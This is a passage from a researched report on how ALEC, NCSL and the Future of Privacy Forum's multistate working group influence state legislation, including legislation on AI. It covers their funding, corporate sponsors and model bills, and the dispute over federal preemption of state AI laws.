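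Merck had a seat on Women in Government's business council, while ALEC gives its corporate members a formal role in writing legislation. Conservative activists including Paul Weyrich, who also helped found the Heritage Foundation, started ALEC in 1973. It is a 501(c)(3) charity with more than 2,000 legislators as members, most of them Republicans. Several hundred companies, think tanks and foundations also belonged when the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied it for *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014).

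ALEC works mainly through task forces on subjects such as taxes, energy and technology. A company, advocacy group or legislator brings a draft bill to a task force, where legislators and private members discuss it and vote. If the task force approves the draft, it goes to ALEC's board of directors, who are all legislators. ALEC then publishes the text, and legislators can introduce it in their own states. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a legislator he would take ideas from ALEC meetings, "disguise them a little bit" and declare them his own.

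Companies can stop a bill in an ALEC task force. *The New York Times* found from meeting minutes that corporate members had sometimes blocked drafts that most of the legislators wanted. ALEC's rules also let it remove a legislator from a task force's leadership for any reason, but a private member only for cause, such as unpaid dues.

Companies also provided most of the money. Hertel-Fernandez reports that legislators paid $50 a year, while private members paid between $7,000 and $25,000, and up to $50,000 more to sponsor an event. At those rates, 2,000 legislators would pay $100,000, as much as four companies at the top rate. ALEC told companies in a newsletter that "nowhere else can you get a return that high." Corporate members often paid for legislators to travel to meetings, through what ALEC called scholarships, and Wyoming's legislature has since decided to reimburse such travel itself.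 Sponsors also paid for entertainment, including a cigar party from Reynolds Tobacco and a shooting outing from the National Rifle Association.

ALEC's bills often matched the interests of the companies on the task force that drafted them. Private prison companies worked on bills for longer sentences, and companies that sold online courses drafted bills requiring pupils to take some. Business associations tend to take vague positions to avoid offending any member. ALEC could avoid this because it divided its work among task forces, where a company could pursue its own bill without the approval of every other company in ALEC.

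### The departures after 2012

In February 2012 a neighborhood watch volunteer in Florida shot and killed Trayvon Martin, an unarmed 17-year-old. The case drew attention to "stand your ground" laws, which allow people to use deadly force in self-defense without retreating first. Gun and ammunition sellers had promoted such a model bill through ALEC. Civil rights groups urged consumer brands to stop funding ALEC, and Coca-Cola, PepsiCo, Kraft and McDonald's all left the group that spring. In April ALEC closed the task force on public safety and elections that had handled the bill.

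Companies continued to leave ALEC. Internal documents that the *Guardian* published in December 2013 showed that it had lost more than 60 companies and almost 400 legislators in about two years. Its income for the first half of 2013 was more than a third below its projection. Google and Facebook announced in 2014 that they would no longer work with ALEC (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014, *Understaffed state Legislatures can give business the opportunity to gain an upper hand*). Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, objected to ALEC's position on climate change.

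ALEC survived because it had hundreds of paying members, and those that left were often companies with a consumer brand to protect. A company that sold mainly to other businesses had less to fear from a boycott and could still gain from a model bill. Under pressure, ALEC gave up the task force that had embarrassed its sponsors, but companies kept their role in writing model bills.

### Who copies model bills

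Hertel-Fernandez studied whether legislators who lack time and staff rely more on bills that companies have helped to write. He obtained a leaked ALEC scorecard listing the model bills each state enacted in 1995, 231 in all. Virginia enacted 21, and the median state enacted three. He combined the scorecard with a 1995 national survey of legislators that asked how they spent their time and which interests supported them.

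His first analysis covered 49 states, leaving out Kentucky, whose legislature did not meet that year. He held constant legislators' ideology, their ties to business or labor, and an index of legislative capacity that combines salaries, resources and session length. His model predicts that a state would enact 14 ALEC bills if its legislators spent the least time on policy, compared with campaigning and constituents' problems, and about two if they spent the most. It also predicts that the most conservative state would enact eight and the most liberal three.

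Higher capacity was also associated with fewer ALEC bills, as was higher spending per legislator on things other than legislators' salaries. Much of that money pays for staff, so this spending measure is the closest the study comes to a direct test of staffing. With controls for the economy, public opinion and the number of bills a state normally passes, low capacity and conservatism still predicted ALEC bills, but legislators' ties to business no longer did.

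The second analysis covered 1,236 legislators in ten states, 53% of whom had introduced or sponsored at least one ALEC bill. ALEC bills made up an average of 15% of each legislator's bills, though the median was 3%. Committee leaders usually have more staff and expertise, so Hertel-Fernandez used leadership positions as a measure of resources. Legislators with no leadership positions were predicted to rely on ALEC for 17% of their bills, compared with 7% for those with three or more. Ideology mattered more than party, and about 36% of non-Republican legislators had used an ALEC bill.

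Hertel-Fernandez also argues that conservatism and low capacity reinforce each other. His model predicts that, among the most conservative legislators, ALEC bills make up 35% of the total for those with no leadership position and 10% for those with at least three. But the interaction term that tests for this reinforcement is smaller than its standard error in the analysis of states and roughly equal to it in the analysis of legislators. His data therefore support a separate effect of each factor better than they support reinforcement.

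These findings are correlations in data from one year. States that copied many bills in 1995 may also differ in ways that Hertel-Fernandez didn't measure. The 1995 totals correlate at 0.43 with those for 2009 but only 0.21 with those for 2008, so a state's reliance on ALEC was only moderately stable. ALEC also compiled the scorecard, although he matched nearly all of its entries to actual legislation in the ten states he checked.

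Comments from legislators support his explanation. Gene Whisnant, an Oregon Republican, called ALEC "a great resource" for a part-time legislator. His staff were his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week when the legislature was out of session. Virginia Delegate Patrick Hope, a Democrat, said that even some of his progressive colleagues introduced ALEC bills because they had heard only one side. "We don't know what we don't know," he said.

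A 2019 newspaper investigation found that over eight years legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied largely from model legislation, and that more than 2,100 of them became law. One of the reporters, Rob O'Dell, said it was the first time anyone could say how much legislation special interests write. Farrell (2019), in *The Lavatories of Democracy*, replied that this wasn't quite accurate, since Hertel-Fernandez had already worked on the subject.

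### ALEC's defense

ALEC describes itself as a nonpartisan partnership between legislators and the private sector, and argues that legislators always have the final say. Legislators sit on the board that approves model bills. No member has to introduce one, and a bill must still pass both chambers and reach the governor. ALEC gives no campaign money. Some of its ideas come from legislators. Montana, for example, passed its "right to compute" law before ALEC adopted a model bill.

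Its supporters add that corporate sponsorship is normal. The National Conference of State Legislatures also takes company money, as do many professional associations. Liberals have built similar groups. In 2012 Joel Rogers, a professor in Wisconsin, founded a library of progressive model bills called ALICE. In 2014 it joined other groups to form the State Innovation Exchange.

These points answer the charge that ALEC is a conspiracy. Liberal Currents' *Against "Mastermind" Narratives* describes it as a matchmaker between legislators and interest groups, which by the 1990s had become something like a business selling companies a chance to write state policy. But ALEC differs from the groups it is compared with. ALICE had little money and no legislators as members. Most sponsors of legislative conferences pay for access to legislators, but they don't get a vote that can stop a draft before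 the board sees it, as ALEC's corporate members do.

Having the final say also gives legislators less control when they have nobody to check the text. A member with good staff can ask them who wrote a bill and who it would hurt, but someone in Whisnant's position mostly has to trust ALEC.

### ALEC and artificial intelligence

State legislators have had to learn about AI quickly. ALEC counted about 130 AI bills in 23 states in 2023 and well over 1,000 in all 50 states in 2025, about 118 of which became law. Its own work on AI began in August 2023 with a resolution favoring market solutions, followed by model laws against sexual deepfakes, which are fake images or videos made with AI.

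In July 2025 ALEC adopted a model law against taxes that single out AI, such as a tax on the computing power used to train models. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, drafted the bill and reported in *Taxing Bias* (2025) that ALEC's public and private members both voted on it.

*State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026), ALEC's guide for legislators, contains seven of its model policies. The most ambitious is the Right to Compute Act, which would let a state restrict the lawful use of computing only if it showed that the restriction was necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. ALEC's list of such interests includes addressing fraud, deepfakes and nuisances from data centers, and managing risk at critical infrastructure. A later legislature could override an ordinary statute like this one, but New Hampshire has considered putting the right in its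 constitution.

Morabito argues that existing laws already cover most harms from AI, including discrimination and fraud, and that mandatory audits would burden small companies most and so protect the largest ones. Some politicians outside ALEC share that worry, including Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, a Democrat, who expressed concern about the effect on industry when he signed his state's AI discrimination law in 2024.

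The toolkit offers much less on frontier AI risk. Morabito tells legislators to avoid "hypothetical fears or science-fiction narratives" and describes AI as a tool that still makes mistakes. None of the seven policies addresses AI-assisted weapons or loss of human control. The Right to Compute Act could make rules against such dangers harder to defend, because a state would have to prove the need for them before the harm happened.

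ALEC also proposes a temporary state Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, modeled on one in Utah. It would advise the legislature and could exempt companies from some rules while they test new products under state supervision. In principle, this would give legislators a source of expertise other than lobbyists, but the office would report to the attorney general, not the legislature. Its duties would include removing barriers to AI and identifying "concrete, non-speculative harms", so it would have little reason to study a danger that had not yet appeared.

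It is hard to say whether AI companies shaped this agenda. Morabito writes that businesses may support ALEC's work but doesn't name those that do. ALEC's free-market principles would probably have led it to similar conclusions without money from AI companies.

More than 400 legislators attended ALEC's 2026 annual meeting in Orlando, where a speaker from the chipmaker Nvidia discussed the growth of AI. According to ALEC, the meeting produced 74 model policies, including one on AI and mental health that relies on disclosure, liability and a voluntary safe harbor for developers. Another opposes bans on new data centers but states that the companies behind them should bear the cost of the centers' electricity demand, a provision that a group working only for the AI industry might have left out.

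## The National Conference of State Legislatures

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) opened in 1975 and belongs to the legislatures it serves. Its members are whole legislatures, not individual legislators as at ALEC, so all of the country's more than 7,000 state legislators and their staff can use its research, training and meetings. NCSL also lobbies Congress and federal agencies on the states' behalf. An executive committee of legislators and legislative staff from both parties governs it, and the presidency has recently alternated between the parties. In 2025 Wayne Harper, a Utah Republican, handed the presidency to Marcus Evans, an Illinois Democrat, with Barry Usher, a Montana Republican, next in line.

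The Council of State Governments is a similar association, but it serves governors' administrations and courts as well as legislatures. The Council's chair and a legislator from each of its four regions have seats on NCSL's executive committee. Its western office, CSG West, covers 13 states and concentrates on problems they share. CSG West's calendar, *2026 Programs & Events* (2026), includes meetings on the Mexican border, the Columbia River and the Colorado River.

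### Where the money comes from

NCSL took in $32.9 million in the nine months to March 2024, according to the accounts in NCSL's *Executive Committee Spring Meeting* (2024).

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and contracts | $14.5 million | 44% |
| Dues from legislatures | $10.5 million | 32% |
| Meeting registrations | $3.4 million | 10% |
| Private contributions | $3.3 million | 10% |
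| Publications, advertising and other | $1.2 million | 4% |

Each legislature owes a base fee plus an amount for its population. For fiscal year 2026, which ran from July 2025 to June 2026, NCSL's officers proposed this formula in NCSL's *Executive Committee Winter Meeting* (2025):

dues = $135,236 + $20.01 × population in thousands

Wyoming, with about 576,000 people, would owe $146,762 in dues. California would owe about $926,000, but NCSL charges both California and Texas a flat $650,000. No legislature supplies more than 5% of the dues, so NCSL could absorb the loss of any one of them. But Wyoming pays about 25 cents per resident and California pays less than two cents, which gives the smallest states the most reason to ask what they get for their dues.

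Dues, which are core funding, provided $12.4 million of the $21.0 million in NCSL's general fund in fiscal year 2024, according to its *FY 2026 Budget Request*. NCSL spent only $2.3 million from the general fund on its policy research division, including $164,000 on the program that covers technology, financial services and communications. Across the whole organization, it spent $19.6 million from grants and contracts. NCSL's core funding is therefore fairly secure, but much of its research depends on money for particular projects.

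### Losing sponsors and losing grants

At the rate of those nine months, private contributions would come to $4.4 million a year. Nearly all of this probably comes from NCSL's own fundraising foundation, which gave out $4.4 million in awards that year. NCSL had set aside $6.05 million as an operating reserve. If every private contributor left at once, the months-of-cover formula gives:

12 × 6.05 / 4.42 = about 16 months

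By November 2024 the reserve had grown to $7.7 million, which would last about 21 months. In March 2024 NCSL also held $4.4 million in other unrestricted funds, but it needed part of that for the rest of the year's running costs. A further $11.6 million was grant money that funders had paid in advance, so it does not count as a reserve.

When a project grant ends, most of the costs it covered end too, because NCSL can stop the travel, cancel the consultants and, if necessary, cut the staff. The rent, computers and accounting department remain. Funders help to pay for these through an overhead charge, which NCSL moves into its general fund. The core budget therefore loses mainly the overhead, and the amount depends heavily on who the funder is. The executive committee's May 2024 papers give the terms of several grants:

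| Funder | Grant | Overhead | Overhead as share of grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Charitable Trusts | $1,715,220 | $85,661 | 5% |
| Casey Family Programs | $262,000 | $0 | 0% |
| Arnold Ventures | $299,879 | $49,980 | 17% |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | $200,000 | $34,680 | 17% |
| Association of State and Territorial Health Officials | $177,000 | $39,195 | 22% |

The last of these passes on federal money. Losing a federal health grant would therefore cost the core budget more than three times as much per dollar as losing the Pew grant. But the Pew grant pays for far more research, covering 12 subjects from broadband to retirement savings, and is more than two and a half times the largest dues bill.

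In its request for fiscal year 2026, NCSL expected spending from grants and contracts to fall to $17.4 million, 11% less than in 2024. It expected overhead payments to fall 21%, from $2.35 million to $1.85 million. Shrinking federal grants would produce this pattern, since they pay more overhead, but NCSL gave no reason in the request. Cautious budgeting may also explain part of the drop, since NCSL budgeted for $1.8 million in overhead in 2024 and collected over half a million dollars more.

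NCSL planned to make up the difference with income from the Legislative Summit, its annual conference and largest event. It expected the Summit to earn $1.8 million after costs, up from $1.3 million in 2024, an increase almost exactly equal to the lost overhead. But Summit income is less predictable. NCSL's *FY 2025 Proposed Budget* (2024) calls the Summit's financial results the largest unknown in each year's budget.

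None of this would keep a particular research team employed if its grant ended. Under NCSL's fundraising rules, staff should consider this risk before they take on a new topic.

### The Foundation and its sponsors

NCSL raises private money through a separate 501(c)(3) charity, the NCSL Foundation for State Legislatures, which dates from 1982. Sponsors choose one of four tiers. The foundation's *Board of Directors Winter Meeting* (2025) lists the sponsors at each tier in January 2025, when the top two tiers had 102 sponsors combined. The counts below come from NCSL's later *2025 Annual Report* (2025), by which time the top two tiers had 111.

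| Tier | Price | Sponsors | Some technology companies in the tier, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitol Circle | $50,000 or more | 43 | Amazon, Google, TikTok |
| Platinum | $30,000 | 68 | Adobe, Apple, Meta |
| Gold | $15,000 | 109 | Microsoft, OpenAI, Waymo |
| Silver | $10,000 | 87 | Credo AI, Palo Alto Networks |

The 307 sponsors come from many industries, and some are not companies. The January 2025 list included labor unions, the Humane Society, Everytown for Gun Safety and the Environmental Defense Fund. It included no group that works mainly on frontier AI risk.

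Losing a $50,000 sponsor would do NCSL little harm, because that is less than 1% of what the Foundation raises in a year. NCSL publishes its sponsors' names and what they pay, whereas Women in Government did not publish the amounts in 2007.

Sponsors mostly get access to legislators for their money. Among sponsors, only the top two tiers could attend NCSL's 2025 symposiums for legislative leaders, one at Lake Tahoe and one in Iceland, where more than 75 leaders visited the parliament. Gold sponsors, such as OpenAI, could also attend a meeting in Philadelphia for "emerging leaders", 50 legislators chosen by their own leaders. About 950 people from Foundation sponsors and 1,599 legislators attended the 2025 Summit in Boston, or roughly three sponsor representatives for every five legislators.

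Sponsors also help run the Foundation. Google, Apple and Waymo, the self-driving car company that shares a parent with Google, each had a lobbyist or policy executive on the Foundation's board in January 2025. Of the board's 55 members, 28 came from companies, trade associations, unions and other private groups, and 27 were legislators or legislative staff. One of the legislators was Senator Robert Rodriguez, the lead sponsor of Colorado's 2024 AI discrimination law.

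The Foundation's board does not govern NCSL. Its president is a legislator, and NCSL's executive committee, which has no corporate members, approved its current bylaws in 2024. Sponsors therefore have much less formal power than ALEC's corporate members do.

### What funders may not do

NCSL's rules for accepting grants require the funder to agree that NCSL will not advocate the funder's position unless NCSL's members have already adopted it as policy. The funder must also leave NCSL "total direction and editorial control" over the work. Staff must consider whether a grant might look like a conflict of interest and be ready to justify the grant to the executive committee, which can reject any proposal. The committee also reviews selected projects worth more than $100,000.

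These rules work well against the crudest kind of capture, in which a funder dictates a report's conclusions, but they have less effect on the choice of subjects. NCSL tries to follow legislators' interests, using evidence such as research requests and pending bills, and to concentrate on topics where impartial information is scarce. It still needs a funder interested in the same topic.

The rules also apply only to grants, not to the access that sponsors buy. Some organizations both give NCSL grants and sponsor it. Pew, for instance, is a major grant-maker, a Platinum sponsor and a member of the Foundation's board.

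### Legislatures that pay late, in part or not at all

On April 26, 2024, two months before the end of the fiscal year, NCSL had received 82% of the dues it had billed. Nine members had paid nothing, including California, Florida, Missouri, New Jersey and Oregon, and Idaho had paid half. Most of the unpaid dues were just late. NCSL expected 56 of its 57 members to pay for that year, and it ended the year with $12.4 million of the $12.8 million it had billed. California owed $650,000 in April, more than the entire shortfall at the end of the year, so it probably paid at least part of its bill.

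The next year's list, from January 3, 2025, again has nine members that had paid nothing. California, Florida and Missouri were among them, but New Jersey and Oregon had paid in full. Connecticut, Iowa, Louisiana, North Carolina and Tennessee were new to this group, and they still had almost six months to pay.

Some legislatures do withhold dues, however. The May 2024 agenda of an NCSL working group on dues included "full, partial and non-dues paying states". In 2018 Gene Chandler, the Republican speaker of the New Hampshire House, announced that he would stop authorizing the payments, according to the Conway Daily Sun. New Hampshire has no general sales tax, and Chandler objected to paying an organization that had long argued that states should be able to make online retailers collect sales tax from their customers.

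The break did not last, and New Hampshire paid its full bills of $151,969 for fiscal year 2024 and $158,052 for 2025. By then a later Republican speaker, Sherman Packard, sat on NCSL's executive committee. The episode exposed a weakness in NCSL's position as a convener. It can stay neutral between the parties in its research, but it has to take positions when it lobbies Congress, and some members will dislike them.

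A legislature can also stay in an association while paying less than it owes. Colorado's dues to NCSL rose from $187,400 in fiscal year 2015 to $250,800 in 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *History of Appropriations for Joint Governmental Agency Dues*. Over the same period, Colorado cut its payments to CSG West, to $135,000 in five of those years. For 2026 it planned to pay CSG West $162,100 of the $239,900 for full membership, or about 68%.

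### The Wyoming dispute

In April 2025 the Management Council of the Wyoming Legislature, a committee of its leaders, discussed which out-of-state meetings it would pay for legislators to attend. It already covered travel to NCSL and CSG West, and it voted to add ALEC. Senate President Bo Biteman, a Republican, said he had gone to a meeting of one of the two groups already covered, which he did not name, and found it had "kind of a liberal bent". The council then began to question whether the state should belong to either group.

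Over two years, Wyoming owed NCSL about $293,500 and CSG West about $271,300, WyoFile reported. These sums were small for a state but not trivial for a legislature with few staff. The council invited both organizations to defend themselves at a later meeting.

NCSL sent Usher, its president-elect, who described himself as a "deep conservative member". He said one of his goals was to change the perception that NCSL was liberal, and that the people in the room decided where its discussions went. Edgar Ruiz, the director of CSG West, pointed out that its officers rotate between the parties and that a Republican and a Democrat co-lead each policy committee.

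Matt Obrecht, who runs the nonpartisan office that serves Wyoming's legislature, testified that about ten years earlier NCSL had given him the help he needed on an ethics question for which he could find no court cases and nothing online. Asked whether the dues were worth it from the staff's point of view, he called them "an absolute bargain for what we get in return". Senator Tara Nethercott, a Republican, said CSG West had helped Wyoming find out that its prison costs kept rising because people were returning to prison after breaking the terms of their probation. That work saved the state $18 million.

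House Speaker Chip Neiman, another Republican, told the meeting, "I had no idea how much our Legislative Service Office utilizes NCSL". The council voted unanimously to sponsor a budget bill that included both sets of dues. The full legislature still had to approve that budget at its 2026 session.

The charge of bias had little support. It came from one senator's impression of one meeting, and nobody offered an example of slanted research, but it still put half a million dollars in membership dues in doubt. The Office of Technology Assessment had faced a similar problem in 1995, when few members of the new majority had used its work. NCSL was luckier because its regular users in Wyoming were the legislature's own staff, who were in the room when members decided, and because Wyoming's leaders asked questions before cutting any money.

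### The AI task force

NCSL has a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and Privacy, which met for a full day in Québec City in May 2024, alongside the executive committee. NCSL's seven task forces had 433 members in 2025, an average of about 60 each. Legislative staff have their own AI working group, which met in Salt Lake City in January 2025. The task force and the staff group are separate from the multistate AI working group that the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington nonprofit, supported.

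The 2025 annual report does not name the AI task force's members or the people who brief it. A legislator would need both lists to judge whether the briefings are balanced. If most of the speakers came from sponsors, that would be a warning sign even if NCSL's staff wrote every paper independently.

Tim Storey, NCSL's chief executive, also promised numerous sessions on AI at the 2024 Summit, and a 2025 course for legislative leaders' chiefs of staff included workshops on it. NCSL's written answers probably matter as much as these events. In 2025 it handled 2,505 research requests, and it tracks bills in all 50 states on more than 40 topics. A legislator with no expert on staff can ask NCSL what other states have done and get an answer from someone who is not selling anything.

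The members also adopt formal policies, which guide NCSL's lobbying. They approved 22 at the 2025 Summit, including one on AI in financial services. In it, NCSL asks Congress to encourage systems that are transparent, understandable and accountable, and to consult the states when it writes AI law for the industry.

### Federal override of state AI laws

In spring 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state and local regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. NCSL strongly opposed it. Its members went to Washington to argue against it, and NCSL wrote formally to Congress. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That November NCSL gave an award to ten senators, six Democrats and four Republicans, for their part in removing it.

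NCSL says that it and its members successfully pushed back against the plan. The vote was so lopsided that it is hard to tell how much difference any one opponent made. The episode is better evidence of NCSL's independence from its sponsors than of its influence. In comments to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI and Google had both asked for federal law to override state rules on AI models. NCSL publicly took the opposite side while it listed both companies as sponsors.

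Sponsors were also least likely to sway NCSL on this kind of issue. Its stated mission includes protecting states from unwarranted federal preemption, the legal term for such an override, and legislators of both parties want to keep their own powers. Sponsors would have a better chance of influencing less visible choices, such as which AI risks get a session at the Summit. NCSL does not reject every federal law on AI. It supported the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent.

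The argument over preemption continued after the Senate vote. In December 2025 President Trump warned states not to regulate AI. Six months later, Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that Congress had stalled and states were increasingly regulating AI. Some of their bills concerned children's use of chatbots or employers' use of AI, while others set out what developers must do to try to prevent a catastrophe.

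In June 2026 Obernolte, the Republican who later co-sponsored the bill for a Congressional Office of Technology, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). That would include many of the rules most relevant to frontier AI risk, because these usually apply to the companies that build the models. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

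The question was still open in early December 2026, when a Utah legislator, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate disagreed about it on a panel (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

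## The Future of Privacy Forum and the multistate AI working group

Wyoming's leaders could question NCSL's officers before agreeing to pay its dues, but the state legislators in the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group had no such leverage over their organizer, the Future of Privacy Forum. The Forum, a Washington think tank that gets most of its money from the private sector, began convening the group in 2023 and withdrew in February 2025, after critics accused it of spreading strict AI bills from state to state.

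### How the group worked

James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, first described his plan for the working group in May 2023. More than 60 legislators from over half the states began meeting that September, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. Their precedent was a data privacy law that Maroney had sponsored and many other states had copied. Technology companies had also told legislators they disliked a patchwork of state rules. Maroney argued that states could settle on common definitions early and still adapt their own AI bills. By October 2024 the group had more than 200 members from at least 45 states.

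The Forum ran the meetings, helped to find speakers and kept the group's web page. It described itself as a neutral convener (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). Its supporters included more than 220 companies and five foundations, according to *Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation*, its slides for legislators. Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were members.

A steering committee of 11 chose the group's topics and speakers. Maroney chaired it, and the others were six Democratic legislators, three Republicans and an official from California's privacy agency. Any state legislator, state official or current member of their staff could join the wider group.

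Meetings alternated between open sessions, where outside experts spoke, and closed ones for legislators and their aides. All followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The Future of Privacy Forum's question-and-answer page about the group, *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, said that participants would not share details of the discussions even with other Forum staff. The Forum's member companies had no contact with the group unless the steering committee invited one of their experts to speak.

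These rules let legislators admit that they did not understand a subject, and kept sponsors from buying access to the meetings, as they can at many legislative conferences. But the Forum published only the names of the steering committee's members, so outsiders could not check whether the rules worked.

### The bills

The page also said that the group did not aim to advance particular policies, though members might draft bills on their own. Several did, and their bills were similar. They covered "consequential decisions" about people, such as whether someone gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. An AI tool that played a large enough part in such a decision counted as high-risk. The bills required both the tool's developer and its deployer, the organization that used it, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Developers had to document the tool's limits. Deployers usually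 had to assess its likely effects, tell people they were using it and let them appeal the decision.

The Forum's slides ranked three tests that bills had used for how large a part AI must play in a decision before the law applies. Suppose a bank's software scores loan applicants and an employee approves nearly every recommendation. If the law covers only AI that is the "controlling factor", the bank can say that the employee decides, and the law does not apply. If AI need only be a "substantial factor", the bank probably has to comply, unless the bill exempts decisions that a person reviews. The lowest threshold covers AI that merely facilitates the decision, so the bank would have little room to argue that the law does not apply.

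Four members of the steering committee sponsored bills of this kind.

| State | Sponsor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Robert Rodriguez, Democrat | Became law in May 2024; the legislature later postponed its start |
| Connecticut | James Maroney, Democrat | Failed in 2024 and again in 2025 |
| Virginia | Michelle Maldonado, Democrat | Failed in 2024; a 2025 version passed, but the governor vetoed it |
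| Texas | Giovanni Capriglione, Republican | Became law in 2025 after its sponsor removed most of its original requirements |

Maroney's failed 2024 bill was the model for Colorado's law, Pluribus News reported, so the states did borrow from each other.

### Frontier AI in the group's work

Maroney told Pluribus News that he was particularly concerned about language models perpetuating discrimination. He cited a Lehigh University study in which Black mortgage applicants were more likely to be turned down than white applicants with identical finances. The group's page also listed privacy, enforcement, regulation of government and business, workforce training and sexual images shared without consent, but not frontier AI risk.

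In December 2024, 62 legislators from 32 states signed an open letter for the group, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The letter mentions loss of control once, in a list of public worries that also includes deepfakes and electricity use. Its closest proposal to a policy on severe harm is a call for human oversight of AI that manages critical infrastructure. The Forum's slides likewise list general-purpose models under additional topics, after four main points about high-risk decisions.

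A law about consequential decisions, like those on loans and job applications, misses most frontier AI risk, such as a model helping someone attack a power grid. The Texas draft could have affected frontier models, but largely by accident, because it prohibited systems "capable of inferring" a person's emotions without that person's consent. Any modern language model can do that from a few lines of text. Meyer (2025), in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*, contrasted the bill with California's vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic harm.

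California and New York enacted the first state laws on frontier models in 2025. FKKS's *Everything You Need to Know About U.S. AI Legislation and Regulation* describes them as applying to large developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, had signed the group's letter, but Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, had not. The group may have helped individual members who cared about these dangers, but it didn't make the dangers a shared priority.

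The group's emphasis matched that of state legislatures generally. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) sorted 210 state bills by subject. Frontier and foundation models accounted for 2.9% of the classifications, high-risk automated decisions for 11.7%, and a separate AI safety category for 5.4%.

### The critics' case

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University, attacked the Texas draft in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in late 2024, before Capriglione filed the bill. Ball concluded that the draft's duties could fall on almost any company larger than a small business that used AI for an important decision. Each company would have to write a report on every such use and redo it twice a year and whenever the developer substantially changed the model. A new state council could also write binding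 rules for AI development.

Ball described the bill as part of a multistate effort "spearheaded" by the Forum and pointed to similar bills from four members of its steering committee. He could find little information about who else had taken part. In his view, a well-funded organization had drafted the core of a policy that might become the national default, with very little public scrutiny.

More than 20 policy organizations sent Texas legislators a joint letter opposing the draft, according to Americans for Tax Reform. Pressure on the Forum itself grew after President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. On January 24, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, challenged the Forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, on social media about the Forum's role in promoting the bills, according to the institute's *Cruz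 calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*. Polonetsky replied that the Forum was a neutral facilitator.

In February, Fox News (2025) published an opinion article by Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the defense software company Palantir. Lonsdale wrote that federal agencies had committed nearly $5 million to the Forum over three fiscal years, and that the Forum had removed a reference to Biden's order from its website. He called the four states' bills "near-identical" and wrote that they would let officials decide what vague terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" meant.

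The critics were right that the process was hard to see from outside. They were less accurate in calling the group an unelected network, since most of its members were elected legislators and each bill still had to pass in its own state. Connecticut and Virginia rejected theirs in 2024. ALEC's corporate members could vote down a model bill in committee, while the Forum's rules gave its member companies no such power. But ALEC puts its name on the bills it adopts, so they are easier to trace than text that members take home from a private discussion group.

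### Withdrawal

On February 25 Polonetsky announced that the Forum would stop supporting the group. He said that legislators had set the group's agenda, that over 90% of the Forum's funding came from the private sector, and that the Forum had neither sought nor received grants for the group or any other work on state legislation. The federal money paid for training on international data transfers and for work on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyze data without exposing personal details.

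Lonsdale's figure and Polonetsky's are hard to reconcile. Spread evenly, $5 million over three years is about $1.7 million a year, which is under 10% of an organization's income only if that income is above $17 million. But both could be correct, because agencies commit grant money before the recipient spends it, sometimes years before.

Polonetsky's statement also praised Vice President JD Vance's criticism of European regulation and said that American companies must win against China. He attributed the withdrawal to fear that misperceptions of the group would damage the Forum's wider reputation. That is plausible, because the group was a small part of the Forum's work and brought in no grants, while the Forum needed both parties and its member companies to keep dealing with it. No funder is known to have asked the Forum to withdraw.

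Legislators lost the staff who had organized the sessions. The Forum continued to publish research on state bills, including *The State of State AI* (2025), and members could still turn to NCSL's AI task force, where Maroney is vice chair.

### Cruz's demand for records

Withdrawing did not end the pressure. On April 7 Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and who had earlier complained about donor-paid fellows in Congress, sent Polonetsky a letter. Senate Commerce Committee (2025) gave the Forum two weeks to hand over:

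- the names of its registered lobbyists and of staff who had worked on the group or on two federal grants
- a list of every meeting on AI since January 2024, with participants' names and titles
- every document or web page it had changed since the 2024 election
- its communications about the grants and about the federal AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up to test advanced models

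The second demand mattered most to legislators because it covered the working group's meetings, including the closed ones. Complying would have given a senator the names of state legislators and aides who had joined on a promise of confidentiality.

Cruz had good evidence for one charge. In February 2024 the Forum announced awards from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, and said in the headline that they would "advance" the White House's executive order on AI. An archived copy from December 2024 still had that headline. After Trump revoked the order and told agencies to end "equity-related" grants, the Forum changed the headline to refer to privacy-enhancing technologies and cut the passages on equity.

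The science foundation's award was for a research network on sharing data while preserving privacy, so the new headline was not false. But the Forum had first presented the grants as support for Biden's policy and stopped doing so when that became dangerous. Polonetsky's statement in February did not mention the change.

Cruz had much less evidence that the grants had paid for work on state bills. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, treated this as established. The letter only said "one wonders" how far the grants had influenced the Forum's work in the states, and cited no payment. Six weeks earlier, Polonetsky had flatly denied that the grants were used for state bills.

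### Who wrote the Texas bill

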